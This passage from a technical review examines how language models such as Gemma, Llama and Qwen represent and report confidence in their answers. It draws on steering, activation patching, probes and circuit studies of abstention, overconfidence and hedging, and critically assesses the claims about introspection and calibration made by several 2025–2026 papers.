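Both hypotheses predict that steering at the confidence colon will change the rating. Only cached retrieval predicts that steering at the newline will also change it, and in earlier layers. To build the steering vector, the researchers contrasted the 25 answers rated highest with the 25 rated lowest. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not accuracy. The researchers scaled the vector to 6% or 15% of the hidden state's usual length, then added it to the hidden state or subtracted it.

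Steering moved ratings in the intended direction at both the newline, where the effect peaked in layers 21–25, and the confidence colon, where it peaked in layers 30–35. It had no effect at the answer colon or at the token after the newline. Steering worked at the last answer token, but the researchers set this position aside because its hidden state also has to represent the answer.

Activation patching tests whether a single hidden state is enough to restore a behaviour that the researchers have disrupted. It takes three runs of the model:

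1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt, and the researchers save its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other prompts, so the model can no longer tell what the answer was.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corruption but put back one saved hidden state, at one position and one layer.

The experiment used 200 answers that Gemma had rated highly. Corruption pushed the ratings down to the lowest grade. Recovery is the share of the lost confidence that returns when a single hidden state is restored, calculated as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). Restoring the newline's hidden state at layer 25 recovered 24.3%, while restoring the next token's hidden state recovered none (−1.4%).

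This recovery is only partial. If a rating of 0.85 fell to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the difference would raise it to about 0.24, or "Chances are slight". Restoring the hidden state at the confidence colon after layer 30 recovered nearly all of the difference, but this is less informative because the model produces its next word directly from that state.

Noising is the reverse test. The researchers left the prompt intact and replaced the hidden state at one position with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence prompts. If the model needs the information at that position, its ratings should change. Replacing the state at the newline changed the ratings somewhat, most of all at layer 25, as did replacing it at the confidence colon after layer 30. Replacing it at the control position again had no effect.

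The newline state might just contain a copy of the answer, which the model could use to work out its confidence later. To test this, the researchers swapped newline states between questions. When a question with a high confidence rating received the newline state of one with a low rating, its rating fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, and they peaked at layer 26. A copy of an unrelated answer should have disrupted the rating regardless of the other question's confidence. The newline state must therefore contain something that correlates with confidence and carries over between questions, though it may not be confidence itself. For example, low ratings probably tend to go with obscure names, so the swaps could be transferring a signal of obscurity.

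The last intervention blocks attention between chosen positions. If the model computed its confidence at the confidence colon, that position would need to attend to the question and answer. Blocking this attention changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking attention to the control token.

Blocking the confidence colon's access to the newline also had no effect, although cached retrieval predicts that it should. The researchers suspected that the signal was reaching the colon through the long instructions, so they tried a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, the same block changed about 21% of ratings, compared with 10% for the control, and its effect was largest in layers 30–36. Blocking the newline's access to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect earlier, in layers 22–28. This order fits a signal that passes from the answer to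 the newline and then to the confidence colon.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that these results rule out just-in-time computation. The results do seem to rule it out at the confidence colon, but the instruction tokens also have access to the answer, and some of the computation could happen there after the request. With the full prompt, blocking every later token's access to the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the newline kept access, 40% still changed, so the newline carries a good part of the information but does not fully replace the other routes. The researchers call cached retrieval the dominant pathway, not the only one.

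The main pattern also appeared with a rating scale from 0 to 100, on math and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral AI, patching and swapping worked at the newline but noising didn't. Probes found information about the rating throughout the model's written reasoning, most strongly at its last token, so the model could presumably get it from there when the newline was noised.

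### How much stated confidence adds to token probabilities

The researchers tested whether Gemma's ratings only reflect the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers. They used six summaries of the answer tokens' log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained only 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the newline's hidden state at layer 40 explained another 38%.

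About half the variance remained unexplained, but no predictor could be expected to explain all of it, because Gemma's ratings of the same answers under two different prompts correlated at only 0.63.

The researchers take the extra 38% as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer, but stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the mean token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. Some of the extra variance may therefore be bias, such as a tendency to give high ratings on certain topics. The six summaries also describe only the answer that Gemma gave. They omit the probability of rival answers, which semantic entropy would capture, so part of the 38% could still be information about the model's output probabilities.

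### From confidence to abstention

The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues examined, in four phases, what else a model does with its confidence. In Phase 1, models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions without the option to decline, and the researchers recorded both the probability of the chosen option and a confidence rating from a separate prompt. Phase 2 added an option to decline, Phase 3 added steering, and in Phase 4 the prompt specified how confident the model had to be to answer. Because the confidence measures came from Phase 1, the option to decline couldn't have influenced them.

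In Phase 2, GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. A rise of 0.1 in its probability-based confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. This effect was roughly ten times as large as the effects of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text.

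GPT-4o followed the thresholds in Phase 4 only loosely. It declined half the time when its confidence was 80%, even though it was instructed to answer if it was more than about 46% confident. Gemma rarely declined under the same wording. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question when the threshold was 100%.

Steering strongly affected how often Gemma declined. The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of probability from the "decline" option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma declines when "decline" is its most probable option, so the shift in probability is nearly the same thing as the decision, measured on a finer scale.

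The steering vector has a similar problem, because the high- and low-confidence groups used to build it also differed in how likely the model was to decline. In the high-confidence group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and "decline" had 0.12. In the low-confidence group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The vector may therefore contain a general tendency to pick "decline" as well as a signal of confidence. Steering shows that this direction controls abstention in Gemma, but is weaker evidence that the direction works by changing Gemma's confidence. The signal also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. When steering made Gemma decline two-thirds of the questions, it got 59.2% of the others right, compared with 53.7% when it answered nearly all of them.

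Stated confidence and probability-based confidence were only modestly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each helped predict abstention when the researchers controlled for the other, even though stated confidence was worse at predicting correctness. Probes of Gemma's hidden state at the answer colon explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in probability-based confidence. After controlling for this hidden state, the researchers found that neither measure helped predict the other. They conclude that the two measures are partial, partly independent readings of a richer internal representation.

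The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which stated and probability-based confidence are two noisy readings of a single signal. The two readings would then disagree a little, and each would help to predict whether an answer is correct.

The answer colon seems to play different roles in the two studies. In the trivia experiments, it contained little information about the eventual rating, and steering, patching and noising there had no effect. In the abstention study, it predicted both kinds of confidence, and steering there had a large effect on abstention. This is probably because multiple-choice questions list the options before the answer colon, so the model can evaluate them before it answers. In open-ended trivia, the model has no answer to evaluate until it has written one.

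### First-order and second-order confidence

Researchers who study human decision-making disagree about whether confidence comes from the decision process or from a separate evaluation of it. In a first-order account, one signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. In a second-order account, confidence depends on another signal that is partly independent of the first. The neuroscientists Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw set out this framework in 2017. For a language model, the first-order signal would be the output probabilities that produced the answer.

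*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) argues that only a second-order system can detect its own mistakes. Greedy decoding always picks the answer that the first-order signal favours most, so on this view the signal gives the model no grounds for rejecting that answer. The argument works for a choice between two options, where the chosen one always has a probability of at least 0.5, but not for open questions, where the best answer can have a lower probability. In an invented example, a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.3 and every other answer less than 0.1. It could then correctly conclude from the first-order signal alone that its answer was probably wrong.

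Their data support their conclusion better than this argument does. They showed Gemma its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Token probabilities predicted which wrong answers it would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Its stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe at the newline was better still (0.96). The newline also held a little information that was missing from the model's outputs. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new one would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while the outputs did no better than chance.

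The researchers repeated the patching experiment on these verdicts. Corrupting the answer reduced Gemma's sensitivity to its errors (d′) from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline's state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Adding noise to the newline had an effect only when the researchers also disrupted the last answer token, which apparently contains much of the same information. The newline state is therefore enough to restore most of the ability to detect errors, but it isn't necessary.

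### Whether this counts as introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that an experiment has to meet two conditions to show introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access. The model's report has to depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which they define more strictly than Fleming and Daw do. The report has to come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was a guess".

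They tested these conditions on two kinds of experiment, neither about confidence. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. A probe given only the input's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels just as well, so the task didn't require privileged access.

In the other, models had to report whether someone had injected a concept into their hidden states by steering. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often could. But they also reported an injection when the prompt had only told them they were obsessed with some topic. They still couldn't tell the two cases apart when the prompt listed both as options. They may only have been detecting that something was unusual.

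The swap experiment shows that Gemma's ratings depend on its hidden states, since the ratings changed while the text stayed the same. This doesn't settle whether Gemma has privileged access, because changing any representation a model relies on will change its output, as Singh and colleagues point out about a similar intervention in another study. A better test would compare Gemma's ratings with those of an outside reader, such as another model of similar ability that sees the same question and answer.

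*Masked by Consensus* ran a version of this test, described earlier, and found that probes of a model's own hidden states had no advantage on the standard evaluation, possibly because the models tended to agree on their answers. The abstention study included a partial control of this kind. Confidence remained the main predictor after the researchers accounted for the question's difficulty, wording and topic. But their measure of wording and topic came from a small text-encoding model and kept only 23% of the variation in that model's output, so it is a poor substitute for a capable reader.

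Song, Lederman and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, under which a model introspects only if its process for judging itself is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and found that models could seem to meet a looser definition of introspection but fail this one. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* reports that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than other models predict it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

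The second-order condition is harder to meet, because the newline signal may represent whether "form" is the right word for a hare's nest, which is a fact about hares rather than about Gemma. Singh and colleagues compare this to sentiment analysis, where a model uses its hidden states to classify a text and nobody thinks it is introspecting.

Two results fit this reading. Gemma can judge answers it didn't write, and it was better at rejecting plausible wrong answers supplied by the researchers (d′ = 2.57) than its own mistakes (1.67). Its ratings of trivia answers also didn't draw on the answer colon, the position most closely tied to how it produced the answer. This independence supports a second-order account in Fleming and Daw's sense, but it also makes the rating look more like fact-checking than a report on how the model arrived at its answer.

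The three Google DeepMind studies differ in how much they claim. The rating study leaves open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense, and the abstention study says its results are consistent with a second-order account but don't prove it. The error-detection study makes the strongest claim, that it provides the first evidence that language models spontaneously develop a second-order confidence architecture. All three use "second-order" in Fleming and Daw's sense, so their claims could be true even if none of these models introspects in Singh and colleagues' sense.

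Singh and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that would help, though they offer no decisive test. One is that later processing uses the signal as information about the model's own state, for example to hedge. The confidence experiments provide some of this evidence, since the newline state affects both ratings and verdicts on errors. Another is that researchers can separate what the signal supposedly represents from the cue that triggers it. For confidence, a lucky guess would be a useful case. Suppose a model picks an answer almost at random, then recognizes it as correct once it is written down. A signal that means "this answer is right" should be high, while one that means "I was guessing" should still indicate a guess.

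## Where internal signal and stated confidence separate

Gemma's ratings draw on an evaluation that the model stores just after its answer. In several other models, though, stated confidence ranks answers less well than a probe does, so some of the internal information seems not to reach the stated number. Three studies from 2026 explain this loss differently. One argues that models represent accuracy and stated confidence in unrelated directions, another that a few components push ratings up, and the third that models express certainty unless something overrides it. Each has good evidence that what it describes exists, but it's less clear how much of the loss this explains.

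### Accuracy and stated confidence as directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two probes in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote three prompts for each problem. With the correctness prompt, the model only had to solve the problem. With the confidence prompt, it had to rate its confidence, from 0 to 100, that it could solve the problem, without solving it. With the joint prompt, it had to give the rating and then the solution. Miao and Ungar saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

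Miao and Ungar sampled 50 answers to each question and trained the accuracy probe to predict the share that were right. They trained the confidence probe to predict the model's confidence rating. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the confidence probe up to 85%. But the two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed for a faithful rating but doesn't use it when producing one.

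Miao and Ungar also computed the confidence and accuracy directions more simply, by subtracting the average hidden state on low-confidence (or low-accuracy) questions from the average on high ones. The cosine between the two directions was up to +0.26 with the confidence prompt, but fell as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt, where the directions partly opposed each other. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that working on the problem interferes with rating confidence.

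The timing makes this explanation unlikely. The hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, and the joint prompt has the model give its rating before the solution anyway. The reversal may instead come from what the model is about to write, since the two prompts end differently. The confidence prompt ends with "Confidence:", so a rating comes next, while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the final answer. The reversal doesn't conflict with Podolak and Verma's finding that reasoning made stated confidence more informative, because their model reasoned first and rated afterwards.

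To test whether the confidence direction affects ratings, Miao and Ungar built a steering vector from 11 versions of the confidence prompt. One version told the model to assume that it was probably wrong, another that it was a capable problem solver. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, and then averaged over questions to get a vector v. They steered each answer token by replacing its hidden state h with

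h + α · n · v / ‖v‖

where n is the average length of a hidden state at that layer. With α = 0.5, they add a vector half as long as a typical hidden state. The average rating of Llama 3.1 8B on math problems was 18 at α = −0.75, 45 without steering and 86 at α = 0.75. A vector built from math problems also moved ratings on trivia and general knowledge.

The vector clearly controls the rating, but these pushes are very large. By comparison, Kumaran and colleagues moved Gemma's ratings with vectors at most 15% as long as the hidden state. Comparing prompts within each question also removes differences between easy and hard questions, leaving mostly the difference between instructions to sound sure and to sound unsure. So the vector may not explain why a model gives a higher rating on one question than on another under an ordinary prompt.

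### Correlated readings from probes at right angles

As with the probes for different datasets, two probes can have a cosine near zero and still detect related things if the entries of the hidden state don't vary independently. Suppose a model's hidden states have two entries, and on four questions they are (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3). An accuracy probe with weights (1, 0) gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a confidence probe with weights (0, 1) gives 2, 1, 4 and 3. The weight vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is zero, but the readings have a correlation of 0.6 because the two entries tend to rise together.

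Two probes can also have a positive cosine but uncorrelated readings. A probe with weights (3, −5) has a cosine of 0.51 with the accuracy probe, but its readings of −7, 1, −11 and −3 have no correlation with the accuracy probe's readings of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The correlation between the readings of two probes with weights a and b is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. In the example, each entry has a variance of 1.25 and their covariance is 0.75, so the formula gives 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6 for the first pair of probes. It reduces to the ordinary cosine only if every entry varies equally and independently.

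*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used covariance-weighted cosine similarity to compare probes for truthfulness. It explained 98% of the variance in how well the probes worked on new kinds of data, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended this result to other models and concepts, and proved why it holds when the two classes are equally common and their readings follow bell curves.

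A probe's weights can also point in a quite different direction from the difference between averages, because the probe may use some entries only to cancel noise in others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measured this in 150 probes that predict which wrongly answered questions a model will get right if it reasons step by step. The average-difference direction was almost identical to the pattern of activity associated with the probe's output, but the median cosine between that pattern and the probe's weights was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-7B. This helps explain how Miao and Ungar could find almost no alignment with one method and +0.26 with the other.

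Further checks in the paper's appendix used ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence. The two sets were about as far apart as random ones. Another check used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of directions whose readings correlate most, and so takes covariance into account. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. Removing the ten accuracy directions left 96–99% of the confidence probe's explained variance, while removing the ten confidence directions left 72–96% of the accuracy probe's. The two signals therefore seem mostly separate but not fully independent.

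Even if the directions encoding a model's accuracy signal and its confidence rating were orthogonal, the model could still compute the rating from the signal, because a layer can read from one direction and write its result to another. The poor match between models' ratings and their accuracy is stronger evidence that information is lost.

### Copying the probe's estimate into the rating

Miao and Ungar used both directions in a two-stage correction. They used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance that the model would solve a problem, and adjusted this estimate with isotonic regression, using separate questions. They then steered the model towards a rating that matched the estimate. To choose the steering strength, α, they tried values from −2 to 2 on validation questions and recorded the average rating at each. For example, if α = −0.4 produced an average rating of 30 (an invented number),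 they would use that strength on any question where the probe's estimate was 30%. The final score for each question was the average of 50 ratings.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

All these results are for math problems. The Brier scores are so low apparently because each rating is compared with the model's success rate over 50 attempts instead of with a single right or wrong answer. The paper reports a four- to sevenfold drop in ECE, but its figures imply a 3.4-fold drop for Qwen and a 10.6-fold drop for Mistral.

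All the information that distinguishes one question from another comes from the probe here. Steering turns the probe's estimate into a number the model writes, so the correction doesn't show that the model can read its own signal. A developer could show users the probe's estimate directly. The published comparison doesn't include that estimate's own score, so it's unclear whether passing it through the model reduces accuracy. The comparison also lacks a constant baseline. The token probability of the answers was off by 69 to 75 points on average, which suggests that the models got most of these problems wrong, so giving every answer the same low rating might have done fairly well.

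Still, the correction does show that the rating can vary usefully from question to question when something pushes it.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, then had the models rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a copy of the conversation with the correct answer instead. For example, when a model gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", they changed it to "politician" in the copy.

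They measured the model's preference for a high rating just before it wrote one:

L = average logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

Each logit is for the first token of the number. For example, if the logits averaged 12 for the high ratings and 4 for the low ones, L would be 8. If the substitution changed those averages to 7 and 6, L would fall to 1. Because L is a difference, raising or lowering every logit by the same amount does not affect it. Across questions, the change in L correlated with the change in the written rating at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

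Zhao and colleagues searched for components only in cases where the correct answer sharply lowered the rating, meaning the model rated its own mistake well above the correct answer. They set aside cases where the correct answer raised the rating, as one would expect, and cases where L hardly moved.

The search used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the change in L. Of about 528,000 possible connections in Qwen, the 3,000 most important were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect, and cutting them removed 75–79% of L. In Llama, the same number of connections accounted for 74%.

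They then tested components one at a time, replacing each one's output with what it had produced on the version containing the correct answer. In Qwen, the largest drop came from a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in layer 30 of 36. In Llama, it came from an attention head in layer 14 of 28. Some early components that had ranked highly in the search had no effect on their own. On PopQA, replacing Qwen's top ten components together lowered L by 8.5, but their individual effects add up to about 20, so these effects seem to overlap a lot. Eight of the ten were in Qwen's top ten on all three datasets.

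A control experiment in the appendix changes the meaning of these results. The researchers tried four replacements for Qwen's wrong answers:

| Replacement for "architect" | Example | Average change in L |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 |

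Replacing the model's answer with a plausible wrong one lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the correct one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components respond to the answer the model gave, largely regardless of whether it is right. They also suggest that stated confidence is mostly independent of the answer, but this control is evidence against that for the selected questions, since changing the answer had a very large effect.

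A simpler explanation is that the model assigns a higher probability to its own answer than to any of the alternatives and rates it accordingly. The mistake would then lie partly in what the model learned about Feilden, and even a faithful rating would be high. The ten components are also only part of the process that produces ratings. When the researchers repeated the search on questions where the correct answer raised confidence, none of the top ten components were the same.

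### Low calibration error from a nearly constant score

Zhao and colleagues then changed these ten components on every question to see if the ratings became better calibrated. They either replaced each component's output with an average from the versions containing correct answers, which they call mean ablation, or subtracted α times the average difference between the two versions. These are the results for Llama on PopQA:

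| Change | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, α = 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Mean ablation lowered ECE by 97%, but a model can also get a low ECE by giving every answer the same low rating, as Channel C did in the twenty-question example. If Llama was right on about 20% of these questions, a constant rating of 0.2 would have an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, almost exactly the result of mean ablation.

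The α = 0.5 row is better evidence that some information survived. Increasing α from 0.5 to 0.6 improved ECE but made the Brier score worse. The answers didn't change, so the part of the Brier score that depends on overall accuracy stayed the same, and the ratings almost certainly became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The setting with the lowest ECE therefore probably didn't have the most informative ratings.

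Results on MMLU are less encouraging. A model that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25, whatever its accuracy. After the best steering, Llama scored 0.242, slightly better than this baseline, and Qwen scored 0.263, which is worse.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their interventions with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy. This doesn't change the model, and it preserves the order of the ratings as long as the curve rises. Platt scaling reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA and beat the best intervention in all four comparisons the paper lists. The researchers say they aimed to test the mechanism, not to beat such methods. But if a simple curve removes nearly all the calibration error, the error was mostly in how the ratings were scaled.

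The interventions had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-7B, where steering lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. For all of these tests, the paper reports only ECE, Brier scores and calibration plots. It doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether the corrected ratings still distinguish right from wrong answers. The experiments show that these components raise the ratings, but not whether removing that effect reveals a better underlying signal.

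### Standing by an answer

If a model's confidence rating mostly reflects its commitment to an answer, the rating should predict what the model later does with that answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using four models without a reasoning stage. The models answered each question and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The verbal ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. The probability of the chosen option predicted the decision and correctness about equally well. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern, with a median difference of 0.16.

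Ratings could predict a model's choices better than its correctness even if they contained only evidence about correctness. A model that declines whenever its rating is low will make choices that match its ratings, even if many of its low-rated answers are right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the option probabilities could explain. In the models without a reasoning stage, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran interprets the remainder as a separate readiness to commit. It could also be a mistaken estimate of correctness, which would affect the model's choice without helping to predict whether the answer is right.

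Results from the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B differ from Miao and Ungar's findings about the loss. Just after the answer, a probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. The model's ratings and option probabilities together predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. So at this position, the probe found little information about correctness that the outputs lacked.

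The weights of these two probes had a cosine of −0.01, which again doesn't mean that their readings are uncorrelated. When Kumaran instead computed directions for stated confidence and option probability from average differences, their cosine was 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4's relevant layers and reached about 0.80 in Gemma 3 27B. Confidence signals are therefore not nearly perpendicular in all language models.

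### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used short logic stories in which the right level of certainty is clear. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B 150 certain stories and 300 uncertain ones, with its reasoning mode turned off. It could express uncertainty in three formats:

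| Format | What counted as uncertain | Wrongly certain on uncertain stories | Errors repaired by boosting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "might" or "could" instead of "is" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Number from 1 to 5 | Any rating below 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The last column comes from an experiment with transcoders, networks that imitate a feed-forward block using a small number of active features. The researchers looked for features that were more active on uncertain stories and also made "might" or "could" more likely as the next word. They boosted the top twenty on the stories the model had got wrong. In the wording row, a 1.5× boost corrected 23 errors and a 2.5× boost corrected 32. The other two rows used a 3× boost.

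Mazzaccara and colleagues also switched off the twenty features on stories where the model had hedged correctly, and its success rate fell from 99% to 0%. When they switched off the twenty features most specific to certainty, the model still got every certain story right. They conclude that certainty is the default, supported by many shared features, and that uncertainty depends on a small dedicated group of features that overrides this default.

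The experiment shows an asymmetry, but grammar may explain part of it. In the wording format, the model continued from a phrase such as "The stamp", and "is" is a very common continuation in any text, so a model might favor it without a general default towards certainty. Many of the influential features on uncertain stories also have labels such as "variations of could" and "possibility", which fits a mechanism for choosing a particular kind of word. But boosting the features also corrected some abstention errors and improved the wording in Italian and Chinese, so they can't represent only specific English words.

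The model seems to have registered the uncertainty only weakly in the stories where it made wording errors. Fewer than half of the features specific to uncertainty were active, and the active ones were only about two-thirds as strong as usual. These errors therefore aren't a clean case of a signal that fails to reach the output. The researchers also boosted the features only on stories they already knew were errors. They don't report whether the same boost would make the model write "might" on stories without uncertainty, so the repairs don't show that it would help the model tell uncertain stories from certain ones.

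The numeric result is the most striking but also the hardest to interpret, because the model rated its confidence in the answer to the yes-or-no question without stating an answer. If it had inferred that the clues didn't determine the answer, it could reasonably have given a rating of 5 to express certainty that the right answer was "not necessarily". The researchers counted a 5 as an error, though it would be correct under this reading of the question.

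The ratings were also stuck near the top of the scale, with an average probability of 0.95 for "5" on the errors. This is common in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Strong enough steering can still move such ratings. When Miao and Ungar steered the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, its average rating fell only from 88 to 86 at α = −0.25, but to 39 at α = −0.5. Perhaps the features behind "might" have little to do with numeric ratings, or perhaps tripling them wasn't enough.

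### A default towards declining

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described what looks like the opposite default in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread. They found a group of "can't answer" features that become active by default when a user sends a message, and that features for familiar people and topics switch off. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses these features and the model replies "Basketball". The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress them, so the model apologizes.

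The researchers tested this by activating the features for known answers in the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

This mechanism can also explain some confident mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several familiarity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. So the model may have answered only because the name was familiar. This fits the conclusion of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states reflect recall more than truth.

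The evidence is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers say they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

The two defaults concern different decisions, so both can be right. The story gave Qwen3-4B all the relevant facts, and it only had to choose between "is" and "might". Haiku had to determine whether it had learned a fact. Haiku gives a wrong answer when its familiarity signal is too strong, and Qwen3-4B does so when its uncertainty signal is too weak. Haiku's default may also depend on its post-training, since the features that switch on "can't answer" respond broadly to the chat format.

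### Hedging as a single direction

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a simpler way to control how much models hedge. They gave factual questions from three datasets to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a prompt that encouraged them to express uncertainty. A 70-billion-parameter model scored how unsure each answer sounded. The researchers then took the average hidden state at the end of the questions with the most hedged answers and subtracted the average for the least hedged ones. Adding the resulting direction to the models' hidden states made answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them less so. A direction computed from one dataset also worked on the other two.

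Ji and colleagues describe this as a single linear feature that governs verbal uncertainty. Their steering shows that one direction is enough to change the wording, but it doesn't rule out others. The result is also consistent with Mazzaccara and colleagues' twenty features. Features within a layer add vectors to the residual stream, so boosting several at once moves the hidden state in one combined direction.

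Hedging and sampled uncertainty were only loosely related. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on PopQA. The last figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. Llama declined 43% of the PopQA questions and, as Ji and colleagues themselves point out, a model that replies "I don't know" in every sample has very uncertain wording but a semantic entropy of zero.

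To bring semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty closer together, they steered answers that seemed likely to be wrong, using a strength based on the gap between the two. For Llama, the share of questions with a confident wrong answer fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average, and the share with a correct answer fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. The share it declined to answer rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, so the direction seems to control abstention as well as hedging.

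Random vectors, used as a control, also reduced confident wrong answers, but by less than the hedging direction did. On Natural Questions, the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the hedging direction. On TriviaQA, it fell from 23.3% to 20.1% and 19.0%, respectively, so most of the improvement there didn't depend on the hedging direction.

### Different models, moments and outputs

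The studies measured different kinds of uncertainty at different points in the process:

| Study | Models | What the model was unsure about | Where the researchers looked | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Base and instruction-tuned, 7–8B | Whether it could solve a problem | Before the answer | Rating from 0 to 100 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 3–7B | A fact it had recalled wrongly | Just before the rating | Rating from 0 to 99 |
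| Mazzaccara and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | What the clues in a story settled | Before the next word | Wording, abstention or rating |
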